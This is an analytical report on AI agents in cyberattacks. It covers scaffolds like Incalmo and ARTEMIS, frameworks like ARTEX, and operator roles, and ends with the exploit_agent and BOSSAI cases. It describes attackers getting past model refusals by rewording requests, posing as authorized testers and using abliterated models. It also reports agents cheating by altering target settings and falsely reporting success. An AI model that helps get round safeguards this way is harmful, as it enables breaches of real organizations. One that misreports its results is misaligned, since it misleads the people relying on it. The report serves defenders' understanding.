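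The relevant cost for a whole attack is the cost per success, which is the price of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose one agent costs $85 per run and succeeds 60% of the time, and another costs $5 and succeeds 10% of the time. The first costs about $142 per success and the second $50, but the second fails nine times on average for each success. If every run targets a single company, such as Marlow Freight, each failure gives someone there another chance to notice. A criminal who doesn't care which company they breach can instead try ten companies once each, so that no company sees more than one attempt.

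Cheap, unreliable agents therefore suit indiscriminate crime better than espionage against a chosen target. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences assume "attacker scarcity", meaning that skilled intrusions take rare expertise and a lot of time, which limits how many targets anyone can attack. A small haulage company may have been safe mainly because no skilled intruder would have spent a week on it. An agent that costs a few dollars per attempt removes that protection, even if most attempts fail.

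### Attackers whom no provider can cut off

Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control once people have downloaded it. Attackers can train away the model's refusals, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw their copy. If they run it on rented computers, the owner could cut off their access, but they could run the same model elsewhere.

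These models' safeguards were little obstacle in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the range.

A patient attacker can wait out the lag. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, when they can find and fix what those models can exploit before attackers have a similar model without the safeguards. Four to seven months is short for a company that has to replace old servers or redesign its network.

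Open models also leave investigators with less evidence. If an attacker runs one on private machines, outsiders may see only the victim's logs, as in the cloud intrusion that Brucato and Clark reconstructed. Those logs record the agent's actions but not its own assessment of what it had achieved.

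## What the software around the model adds

A better scaffold can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, which matters most to attackers who rely on cheap or open-weight models. To measure how much it helps, researchers have run the same model with different software around it on simulated networks and one real network.

### What each component is for

Each common component of a scaffold compensates for a weakness seen in the logs of failed attacks. For example, an agent that plans badly does better with smaller tasks. It may spend hours on the wrong machine if it is told to steal Marlow Freight's contracts. Being asked only to find out which machine holds the contracts gives it a question it can answer and a clear point at which to stop.

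The scaffold helps an agent that loses track by keeping a separate record of the machines it has found and the logins it has tested, so that this information stays available after pages of later output. A separate check catches false reports of success, and works best when it tests something outside the model, for example by trying the login. Higher-level actions help an agent that can decide what to do but makes mistakes in its commands. The agent picks an action such as "scan this network" from a menu, and ordinary software issues the commands. Parallel agents shorten a slow search, because one can examine the file server while another examines the payroll system.

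Like the other components, higher-level actions and parallel agents have drawbacks. A menu of higher-level actions includes only those its programmers thought of. Running several agents in parallel costs more than running one, and the agents may duplicate each other's work.

### Incalmo and higher-level actions

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measured effect of a scaffold. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each network five times with an ordinary command line and instructions written with an expert's help, and five times with Incalmo. Each attempt could last up to 75 minutes.

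With Incalmo, the model only chooses the next task from five kinds, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry it out. Other parts of the software keep a record of the network and work out possible routes through it.

| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Command line | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it obtained at least one key asset | 3 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
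| Networks where all five attempts obtained one | 0 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Networks where it obtained every key asset over the five attempts | 0 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Logs from ten of the networks show what went wrong when models used the command line. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the attack, and the model carried out 6 to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Command output also cluttered the model's record. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

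Singer and colleagues then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, using the same ten networks and ten different models. Without direct access to the network record and the suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Without the five high-level tasks, no model succeeded on any network, so these tasks mattered more than the record and routes.

The menu of high-level tasks probably helped so much mainly because it left the agent fewer steps to get right. Suppose that moving to another machine takes eight actions and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, without retrying. It completes one move 43% of the time and four moves in a row about 3% of the time. If a program completes each move 98% of the time, the agent gets through all four 92% of the time. Badly worded commands cannot be the whole explanation, because even without the high-level tasks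 the models could choose from 19 smaller ready-made actions.

Much of the competence in these attacks therefore came from programmers. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five programs with agents running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tried, though it could succeed when they replaced only one. In its summary of earlier results, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of Incalmo's tools with the test scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. The simulated networks had no defenders, and every flaw was publicly known.

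The model's planning still limited the results. On the three networks where the model never succeeded, the attacker had to scan from both inside and outside the network, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results. On some others, it took one valuable item and stopped.

Mamun and colleagues object that a layer like Incalmo hides an important kind of failure, because the model never has to recover from a badly worded command. This is a fair criticism of Incalmo as a test of models, but an attacker doesn't care whether an attack succeeds because of the model or the software.

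### How much a good plan helps

Mamun and colleagues had their agents write their own commands and varied the plan instead. The agents worked from an expert's list of tasks, from a list they wrote themselves, or without a list (fully autonomous). The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in its best run.

| Model | First scenario: expert's list | Own list | Fully autonomous | Second scenario: expert's list | Own list | Fully autonomous |
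|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 95% | 25% | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 46% | 20% | 50% | 13% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 33% | 56% | 36% | 40% | 18% | 27% |

The expert's list gave the best result in seven of the eight comparisons. It also saved time and tokens. In the first scenario, Sonnet 4.5 finished all nine of the expert's tasks in 17 minutes, using 129,000 tokens. With no list, it ran for 199 minutes, used 1.25 million tokens, and left 4 of its 20 tasks undone.

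A list that the agent wrote for itself was much less useful. In the second scenario, three of the four models completed a larger share of tasks in fully autonomous mode than with their own list. One possible reason is that the fully autonomous agents built a structured map of the network's machines, accounts and permissions before acting, and marked which details they had observed and which they had only inferred. Mamun and colleagues describe this map only for the autonomous mode, so their results can't separate the effect of losing the list from the effect of gaining the map.

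The percentages are also hard to compare across modes. An agent that writes its own task list can fill it with easy tasks, and one list had 9 entries while others had 20. Each figure comes from the best of several runs, so an attacker with one attempt should expect a worse result.

Even the clearest result, the advantage of the expert's list, is an upper limit on what task division can do, because a scaffold attacking an unfamiliar company would not have a list from someone who had already solved its network. In the second scenario, even such a list wasn't enough.

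### ARTEMIS against human professionals

Real networks are messier than simulated ones, so a scaffold may perform differently on them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large research university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. They recruited ten security professionals, gave them student-level accounts and asked each for at least ten hours of work. They also ran several existing agents and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS.

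In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, which can work in parallel, and a separate component checks each finding before the system submits it. The scaffold also periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary, which let it work for 16 hours, though the researchers scored only the first ten hours. Each valid flaw earned points for its technical difficulty and severity.

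| Participant | Rank out of 15 | Flaws reported | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, a simpler research agent, with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The last three rows are for the same model, but the highest score is almost three times the lowest. ARTEMIS hardly helped GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold, a difference Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They had not expected a gain on single tasks, because ARTEMIS supplies planning and organization, not knowledge of hacking.

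ARTEMIS had an advantage on the university network partly because it kept working. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS also followed up several leads at once, with up to eight agents working in parallel, while one of the humans noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

ARTEMIS's separate check did not eliminate false reports. Two of the 11 findings from the mixed-model version and five of the 11 from the GPT-5 version were invalid, while eight of the ten humans submitted no invalid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have seen immediately.

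The abstract reports both a second-place finish and a price of $18 an hour, but these belong to different versions. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that the researchers give for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. Over the ten scored hours, it still cost less per valid flaw, about $30 compared with $66, but it also reported five false ones that somebody would have had to weed out.

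The ranking is also better evidence of skill at searching than of operational competence. The best humans were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. On one system, 80% of the humans found a flaw that gave control of Windows machines, but ARTEMIS missed it and reported minor faults. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each at least once. It evidently had the technical skill to find them but lacked the judgement to know where to look.

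The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have stopped. The second-place finisher could easily have placed fourth, because the researchers ran each version only once and designed the scoring system themselves.

Incalmo was also tested and found nothing. Lin and colleagues say its rigid task structure kept it stuck in early reconnaissance. The model may also have contributed, since they used GPT-5, which Singer and colleagues had been unable to test because OpenAI's safeguards blocked attacks. Even so, Incalmo's menu of actions may well not suit a university network, although it suited 37 of 40 simulated ones.

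### Whether better models make scaffolds unnecessary

By September 2025, Anthropic was testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some of Incalmo's networks without using the Incalmo software. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* explains that the model had become good enough to work with an ordinary command line, and concludes that specialized scaffolds become less necessary as models improve.

Anthropic published a comparison of models with and without Incalmo on one of these networks, a simulation of the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. With only a command line, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without finding the targets. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 stole data without Incalmo, but in only two of five attempts. On five of the nine networks Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.5 made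 no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

Sonnet 4.5's success also depended on recognizing a famous flaw from 2017 and remembering how to exploit it, so the model's knowledge replaced one of the things that Incalmo supplied. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, took Anthropic's results as a sign that automatic exploitation will bring major change to cybersecurity. The later results on harder networks support this view better than the Equifax simulation does.

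AISI provides stronger evidence that the model matters. It used a simple scaffold for all its time-horizon estimates, so elaborate software cannot explain the near-perfect scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But with scores that high, the tests cannot measure how much a better scaffold would add.

Separating the effect of the model from that of the software around it requires varying both. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) combined three models with five ways of organizing agents and ran each combination on 20 small programs, with and without access to the source code. Each program had one flaw that the system had to find and prove. Instructions, tools and budgets stayed the same across all 600 runs.

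Success rates ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% depending on how the agents were organized, but only from 47.5% to 52.0% depending on the model. In the worst arrangement, a central planner chose the most likely flaw and the other agents tested only that one. A single agent that worked down a list of possible flaws until it could prove one succeeded 50.8% of the time. The best arrangement ran three such agents independently and kept the best result.

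More agents therefore helped only if the scaffold also allowed for a wrong first guess. The three independent agents cost about two and a half times as much per proven flaw as the single one. At least one of the three succeeded 64.2% of the time. If each had a 50.8% chance that did not depend on the others, that figure would have been 88%. It was lower because the agents tended to fail on the same targets.

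*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) advocates combining scaffolds of different designs as a remedy, which should help if different designs fail on different targets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found something similar for agents outside hacking, where changing the scaffold could change which tasks a system solved without raising its overall score. On some benchmarks, it also changed which model looked best. A poor result for an open-weight model may therefore mean the testers gave it an unsuitable scaffold.

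David and Gervais tested three models that were about equally good at these tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, so their results don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. If they had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, the choice of model would have decided the result. Their targets were also tiny, none longer than 44 lines of code, so the study covers finding and proving a flaw but no later stage of an attack.

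Better models seem to replace some components, such as ready-made commands, sooner than others. These commands make up for missing skill, and the Astra models could already build and repair their own tools on Zero Energy. Outside checks and parallel work should keep their value longer, because no model can tell whether a password works without trying it, and one agent can't examine fifty machines as quickly as ten can.

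### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

Attackers no longer have to build their own scaffold, as GTG-1002 did. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*, published with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant on 30 October 2026, warns of highly automated intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. These are complete scaffolds for penetration testing, the authorized hacking that companies commission to find their own weaknesses.

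The NCSC has seen the same development in Britain. In November, it reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said ARTEX was the framework attracting the most attention and named five others: Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. ARTEX was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

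The NCSC said that these frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability", but also that the tools their agents use give attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. These statements are consistent if the uplift comes from how the agents use the tools. Martin reports that the NCSC credits the frameworks with working faster than humans, searching exhaustively, learning immediately from failures and costing little to run at scale.

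Incalmo's results support this reading. Although Incalmo used only known flaws and conventional programs, it raised the number of networks where the same model succeeded from 3 to 37. Individual hacking tools have been free to download for decades, but an attacker needed the patience and experience to use them in the right order.

The spread of frameworks will also make it harder to tell high-risk attackers from low-risk ones by their orchestration, meaning how well they combine AI and tools into an operation. Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned up to March 2026 that the two groups differed in orchestration and no longer in technical skill. That was reasonable for those accounts, but a framework that anyone can download supplies much of the orchestration.

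A framework still needs a model, and the NCSC says attackers use cheap, capable open-weight models or buy model access from illegal resellers. Its account gives no failure rate for these attacks, and companies where an agent got stuck may never report the attack.

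## What a human operator adds

A downloadable framework gives an attacker tools, memory and a way to divide up the work, but attackers have kept some decisions for themselves. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described in September 2026, agents carried out or coordinated the attack. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them.

### The decisions people have kept

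Choosing a target takes little time, but all the later work depends on it. An agent can list a thousand haulage companies with outdated software, but a human operator has to decide which one to attack, perhaps because it carries parts for an arms manufacturer or seems likely to pay a ransom. In the Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, agents ran commands on victims' systems and collected passwords, but a human made each targeting decision.

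Operators also reject false results, as GTG-1002's had to. According to PentesterLab (2026), a training site for penetration testers, agents also "cheat, a lot" when asked to prove that a flaw is exploitable. They may quietly change the target's settings or use information that an attacker would not have. This matters to a criminal who tests an exploit on a laboratory copy of the victim's system, because an exploit that works only with loosened settings will fail on the victim.

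A stuck agent may need only a hint. Hints were enough for ARTEMIS to find flaws it had missed on the university network, but Lin and colleagues already knew where those flaws were. An operator in a real attack has to notice that the agent is searching in the wrong place and guess where to look instead, which takes some knowledge of networks.

The operator may also know what stolen data is worth and when to give up. Some agents have quit too early, after 20 minutes, and others have persisted too long, making 15 attempts at the same credentials. People don't always know when to give up either. The Russian-speaking criminal behind GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

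### Why a few checks go a long way

Suppose an attack on Marlow takes an agent 20 hours. At some point the agent makes one serious mistake, such as recording a dead login as a working one, and everything it does afterwards is useless until someone notices. If the mistake is equally likely at any moment and nobody looks until the end, it wastes ten hours on average. Regular checks by the operator reduce the loss:

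| Checks during the attack | Average time wasted |
|---|---|
| None | 10 hours |
| 1 | 5 hours |
| 4 | 2 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour |

The first check saves five hours, while going from four checks to nine saves only one more hour. If each check takes five minutes, four checks take the operator 20 minutes and save the agent eight hours.

The operator can help even more by choosing when to check. Checking a password before the agents try it on every machine in the office is much more useful than checking it afterwards. GTG-1002's operators placed their approvals at points like this. But checking only helps if the operator can recognize the mistake, for example by telling a working login from a redirect to the login page.

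### A ransomware attack in ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an attack in which a human set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. Specialized agents did the technical work, passed information to each other in structured text files and changed their plans as results came in. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the attack and negotiated with the attacker over the ransom.

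The attacker got in through a public API, an interface that lets other programs exchange data with the company's software. An agent then mapped the services inside the network. Other agents searched the company's source code and found passwords and access tokens that programmers had written into it. With these tokens, the attacker entered the system where the company keeps its secrets and took the main administrative credentials. The attacker then targeted the software that automatically builds and releases the company's programs, and got keys to its cloud accounts. Those keys also gave access to the company's own AI models, so the attacker could run further parts of the operation at the company's expense.

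The attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems, but was stopped by branch protection, a setting that blocks changes to important code unless they meet certain conditions, such as approval by a second person. The agents had the same rights as the people whose credentials were stolen, and those rights were apparently not enough to make these changes.

The agents had more success ensuring the attacker could come back. They set up overlapping ways in through login keys, cloud identities and three other parts of the company's systems. A human intruder can do this too, but has to remember each way in and test whether it still works. Unit 42 points out that agents can maintain and test all of them in parallel.

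The attack used more than 50 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue in less than ten hours, compared with 30 techniques for GTG-1002. Unit 42 estimates that the same work would have taken several red teams (professionals who simulate attacks) about two weeks. By that estimate, the attacker was more than 30 times as fast in elapsed time, or at least eight times as fast in working hours if two weeks means ten eight-hour days. Both figures are rough because Unit 42 does not explain how it reached its estimate. The attack did not require a previously unknown flaw or elite skill.

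The attacker also had an agent leave an 80-page technical audit of the company's security, with dozens of findings that the attack had exploited. At two minutes a page, the audit would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to read, more than a quarter of the duration of the whole intrusion. An operator who checked every finding would have slowed the attack considerably.

Some of this account comes from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the negotiations that the attack had used frontier models and specialized agent frameworks. The attacker was demanding a ransom, and so had good reason to sound formidable. However, Unit 42 also found its own evidence of AI use, including scripts that it is highly confident an AI wrote and parallel calls to several models. More importantly, Unit 42 doesn't say how many decisions the human made, how many mistakes the agents made, or how long the attacker spent preparing.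 Its description fits the middle of the range of autonomy, where an operator directs agents, although it calls the breach autonomous.

### Six hours of credential harvesting

Stealing logins in bulk seems to need less supervision. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the second quarter, includes a campaign, reported in September, in which a criminal used a team of AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the criminal, probably motivated by money, first broke into an organization's cloud systems. The criminal then built the agents from a programming chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions, with prepared playbooks for scanning and collecting logins. The agents then solved technical problems and switched network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked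 legitimate.

According to ITPro, the campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The first break-in happened before the agents started work, so the six hours apparently don't include it or any time spent writing the playbooks.

The task suits agents unusually well. Each target is separate, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others, and the attack needs no long chain of dependent steps. The agents can also tell from the targeted service's response whether a login works, so they don't have to rely on their own judgement. The criminal could make the few important decisions at the beginning and then leave the agents to work alone.

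Attackers can still fail to build such a system. Google also caught a suspected Chinese espionage group using its Gemini model to design a framework for scanning and early intrusion. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while it was still trying to build the framework. As of that September report, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. By 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks.

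### BOSSAI's twelve agents

In *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November, the security company Acronis reports finding a lone operator in Taiwan who had connected twelve AI agents. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, and others looked for flaws and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organizations in eleven countries. The targets included banks, universities, military systems and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data.

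Much of the operator's trouble came from the models. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. The operator had to fall back on "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their refusals, and run them on local computers. These models were less capable, were short of computing power, and made many mistakes. They were also prone to inventing things, especially when they handled a lot of data.

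The operator also had more output than one person could handle. The agents had instructions not to bother the operator, which prevented constant questions but left them to decide unclear cases themselves. They skipped a military base in Honduras because they judged it out of scope, although the operation targeted other military systems. A human could have settled the question in seconds. Acronis attributes this to too much autonomy, but a badly written scope may be as much to blame.

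Building BOSSAI took some skill, but its operator got less help from the leading models than a far less capable attacker had gotten a few months earlier.

### Operators with little skill

That attacker used Claude and Codex to breach the 14 companies mentioned earlier. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is the first-hand research, based on the attacker's own files. He ran the agents on a server he had broken into, and its owner noticed, copied his whole working directory and passed it to the researchers. The directory contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, so many that the researchers had Claude write a tool to help them read the logs.

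The attacker used a copy of Claude stolen from a software developer, whose server the attacker compromised on 2 February 2026 and copied two weeks later. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the work. According to Help Net Security, the attacker could give instructions as vague as "recon this", and Claude would research the target's exposed services, look for flaws, write exploit code, confirm access and collect data. The attacker described everything as an authorized test. Across all the sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex raised one, and the attacker could usually get past them by rewording the request.

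The attacker even had Claude estimate what the loot was worth, and it ranked several victims by projected dollar value in a report titled "Goldmine". Turning the loot into money was harder. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* mentions an attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency, but the logs don't confirm that the attacker earned anything. Most of the models' objections also came at this stage, because a real security tester has no reason to sell a client's data.

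He was equally bad at protecting himself. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which gave his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. A competent criminal would have kept this information off the machine running the attacks. The agent supplied technical skill but not that caution.

The attacker in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* also had limited ability but reached many victims. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are firewalls that many companies also use for remote access, in over 55 countries. They looked for management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts protected only by a password, without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

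Language models wrote the tools and the attack plans, which included time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model working logins and the full internal layout of a victim's network, and asked how to reach the remaining systems. At some organizations, the attacker took every password record from the servers that control logins and targeted the backup systems, a common step before ransomware.

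The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated routes. Their notes record patched software, closed ports, and flaws that didn't apply to the target's operating system. They concluded that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". When they met hardened targets, they moved on to easier ones, which is a sensible decision about when to stop for a criminal who doesn't care which company pays.

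AWS found that the AI-written commands were technically accurate, but that the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the plan or repair an exploit that failed. In GTG-1002, by contrast, the operators corrected their agent's mistakes. How the attackers used AI may explain the difference from the 14-company case. The FortiGate attacker seems to have used it mainly to write plans and programs and then run them, which left the debugging to a human who couldn't do it. Claude Code could read an error message itself and try something else. The targets may also have differed in difficulty, and neither account shows which factor mattered more. Press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* repeat Amazon's findings, so they don't independently confirm them.

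### What skill still buys

The five cases divide the work differently:

| Case | Reach | The operator's part | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack | One company, in depth | Set objectives and made the main decisions | Branch protection blocked the backdoors |
| Credential harvesting | Thousands of logins | Broke in first and wrote the instructions | – |
| BOSSAI | Hundreds of targets, fewer confirmed breaches | Built the system and set its scope | Refusals, mistakes and too much output |
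| 14 companies | 14 breaches | Gave vague instructions | No confirmed income, and he exposed his identity |
| FortiGate | More than 600 devices | Followed AI-written plans | Could not get past hardened systems |

An operator's skill evidently shows more in how far an intrusion gets on a difficult network than in the number of victims. Even an attacker of low to medium ability reached more than 600 devices by trying weak passwords.

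In September, researchers directing Claude Opus 5 got into OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that they exploited a flaw in a forum together with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login open many services. Their success suggests that a good model makes capable people faster, since researchers who take on OpenAI were presumably highly skilled already. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, takes the case as a sign that AI is reducing the skill needed for sophisticated hacking, but the 14-company case is better evidence of that.

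Anthropic makes the broader claim that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, who worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist also worked with Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it to take over at least four sites, which goes well beyond trying weak passwords. But Anthropic infers from the result that AI closed a gap in ability, and it isn't clear how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand.

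Anthropic also found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations where a human directed every step. This may be because a skilled person finds the difficult way in and agents then repeat it with little effort. In the GTG-50020 case, for example, after one attack on an AI company succeeded, the criminal used the same route against about thirty others in four days, with small changes for each.

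AI has reduced the skill needed to breach a poorly protected company. None of these cases shows an unskilled operator breaching a well-protected one, though the models used in the 14-company case were at least one generation behind the best available at the time.

### Careless operators are easier to study

Much of this evidence exists because attackers or their agents made mistakes. OALABS got its logs because the attacker worked from a server he didn't control. Amazon found the FortiGate attacker's plans, stolen data and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible machine. In another operation, Unit 42 could inspect the attackers' tools because their agent had started a file server that exposed everything in its home directory, and no human caught the error in time.

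Talos, Cisco's threat research group, based a study on prompt logs and remarked that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the logs came from hackers of all skill levels. Even so, people who leave their records on the internet are probably less careful than most attackers, so the published cases may make operators look less competent than they are. The cases may also make agents look more successful than they are, because an attack that fails at the first login page rarely prompts an investigation.

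Most of the accounts also come from companies that sell protection. Unit 42's article ends by offering its AI defence service, and Google's November announcement promotes a Google product. This doesn't make their technical findings wrong, but an estimate such as two weeks of work done in ten hours deserves more caution than a log entry. AI developers' evidence is limited in a different way, because they can observe only the attackers who use their own models.

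*AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 reported attacks since 2023. AI assisted a human in 197 of them, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers. These figures can't show how attackers divide the work of an intrusion between humans and AI, because many of the assisted cases are frauds, such as fake video calls from a company's boss.

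### How many targets one person can supervise

The operator's attention limits the number of victims, as does the agents' speed. Suppose an operator works ten hours a day and spends 20 minutes on each company, choosing it, approving a few steps and looking through the results. The operator can then handle 30 companies a day. If the agents also submit six false findings per company, and each takes ten minutes to reject, each company takes 80 minutes. The operator can then handle only seven a day, about a quarter as many, even though the agents work as fast as before.

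Fewer false reports mean more victims, even if the agents' success rate on each company stays the same. Some attackers get part of this benefit from scaffolds that test each finding before a human sees it.

Operators can also settle for shallower attacks. The FortiGate campaign reached an average of about 15 devices a day. One person working ten hours a day would have 40 minutes for each. Amazon attributes the shallow intrusions to lack of skill, and the failed exploits it recorded support this. But even a skilled person with 40 minutes per device might not have got much deeper without an agent.

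This limit affects bulk data theft least. One suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a software provider in about 34 hours, or roughly 50 minutes per customer. Agents did nearly all of the work. According to Anthropic, operators in such attacks often don't understand each victim's systems and leave the details to the AI. This works because they want much the same thing from every victim, mainly customer records and logins.

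Espionage demands more attention per victim. After stealing the software of a drone's vision system, GTG-20006 spent several days working out how the product was built and who supplied its parts. Another group, GTG-10007, aimed its automated work at about fifty organizations around the world, but its operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the group may have been short of people, since the hands-on work needed operators present while the automated work kept running when they were away.

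Extortion still involves the operator, even when agents have handled the whole intrusion. The attacker in Unit 42's case had to negotiate with the victim, and someone who breaches 30 companies in a day may have to conduct 30 negotiations.

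## Attacks that ran without an operator

In some attacks in 2026, nobody approved the agents' steps or corrected their mistakes. Some of these attacks came from systems that criminals had built to run unattended. Others came from agents that were taking hacking tests and attacked real organizations without being told to. The test incidents are much better documented because the testers have the agents' logs, which often include the agents' reasoning. Investigators of the criminal systems have had to work from whatever the criminals exposed.

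### exploit_agent: from patch to attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Google named the system behind it exploit_agent. The system compares the code of widely used web software before and after each security patch, infers from the changes which flaw the vendor has fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it automatically (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Several agents share the work, using both frontier models and models on local machines.

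A patch shows an attacker roughly where the flaw is, so exploit_agent has much less to search than an agent looking for an unknown flaw. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google thinks attackers may find this approach more efficient. The exploit can work on any site that hasn't installed the patch.

The attackers had left the system on an exposed server, together with data stolen from victims. The victims appeared to be mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held scripts for exploring internal networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder keep control of a web server. One script deleted webshells installed by rival attackers.

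It is less clear that AI ran whole intrusions. Otto quotes Google as claiming that attackers used such tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers only getting in. The scripts show that the attackers had prepared for later stages, and the stolen data shows that some attacks reached them. But files on a server can't rule out that a person started the scripts and picked out the data.

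An attack on a website can be very short. If the site's data is on the server that runs it, an intruder only has to get in and copy it. So AI may well have run some of these attacks from end to end without completing the long chain of dependent steps that the Zero Energy range required.

People certainly did some of the work beforehand. A comment in Russian in the configuration file tells whoever sets up the system to enter the access keys there and not in the chat. The focus on French sites suggests somebody chose the targets, unless the attacked software is especially popular in France.

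Otto gives no success rate for exploit_agent, but reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of 21 October, when two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, were patched. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. That would happen if people asked a model for an exploit and published its answer without trying it, which is another form of the false success report.

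It is weaker evidence about exploit_agent, which runs the exploits it writes and so may detect whether they work. If a model's exploits work 5% of the time, someone who publishes a single attempt will publish a broken exploit 95% of the time. A system that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of producing at least one working exploit, which it can then use on every unpatched site. Attempts by the same model probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a large number of broken exploits should give defenders little reassurance, since an attacker needs only one that works.

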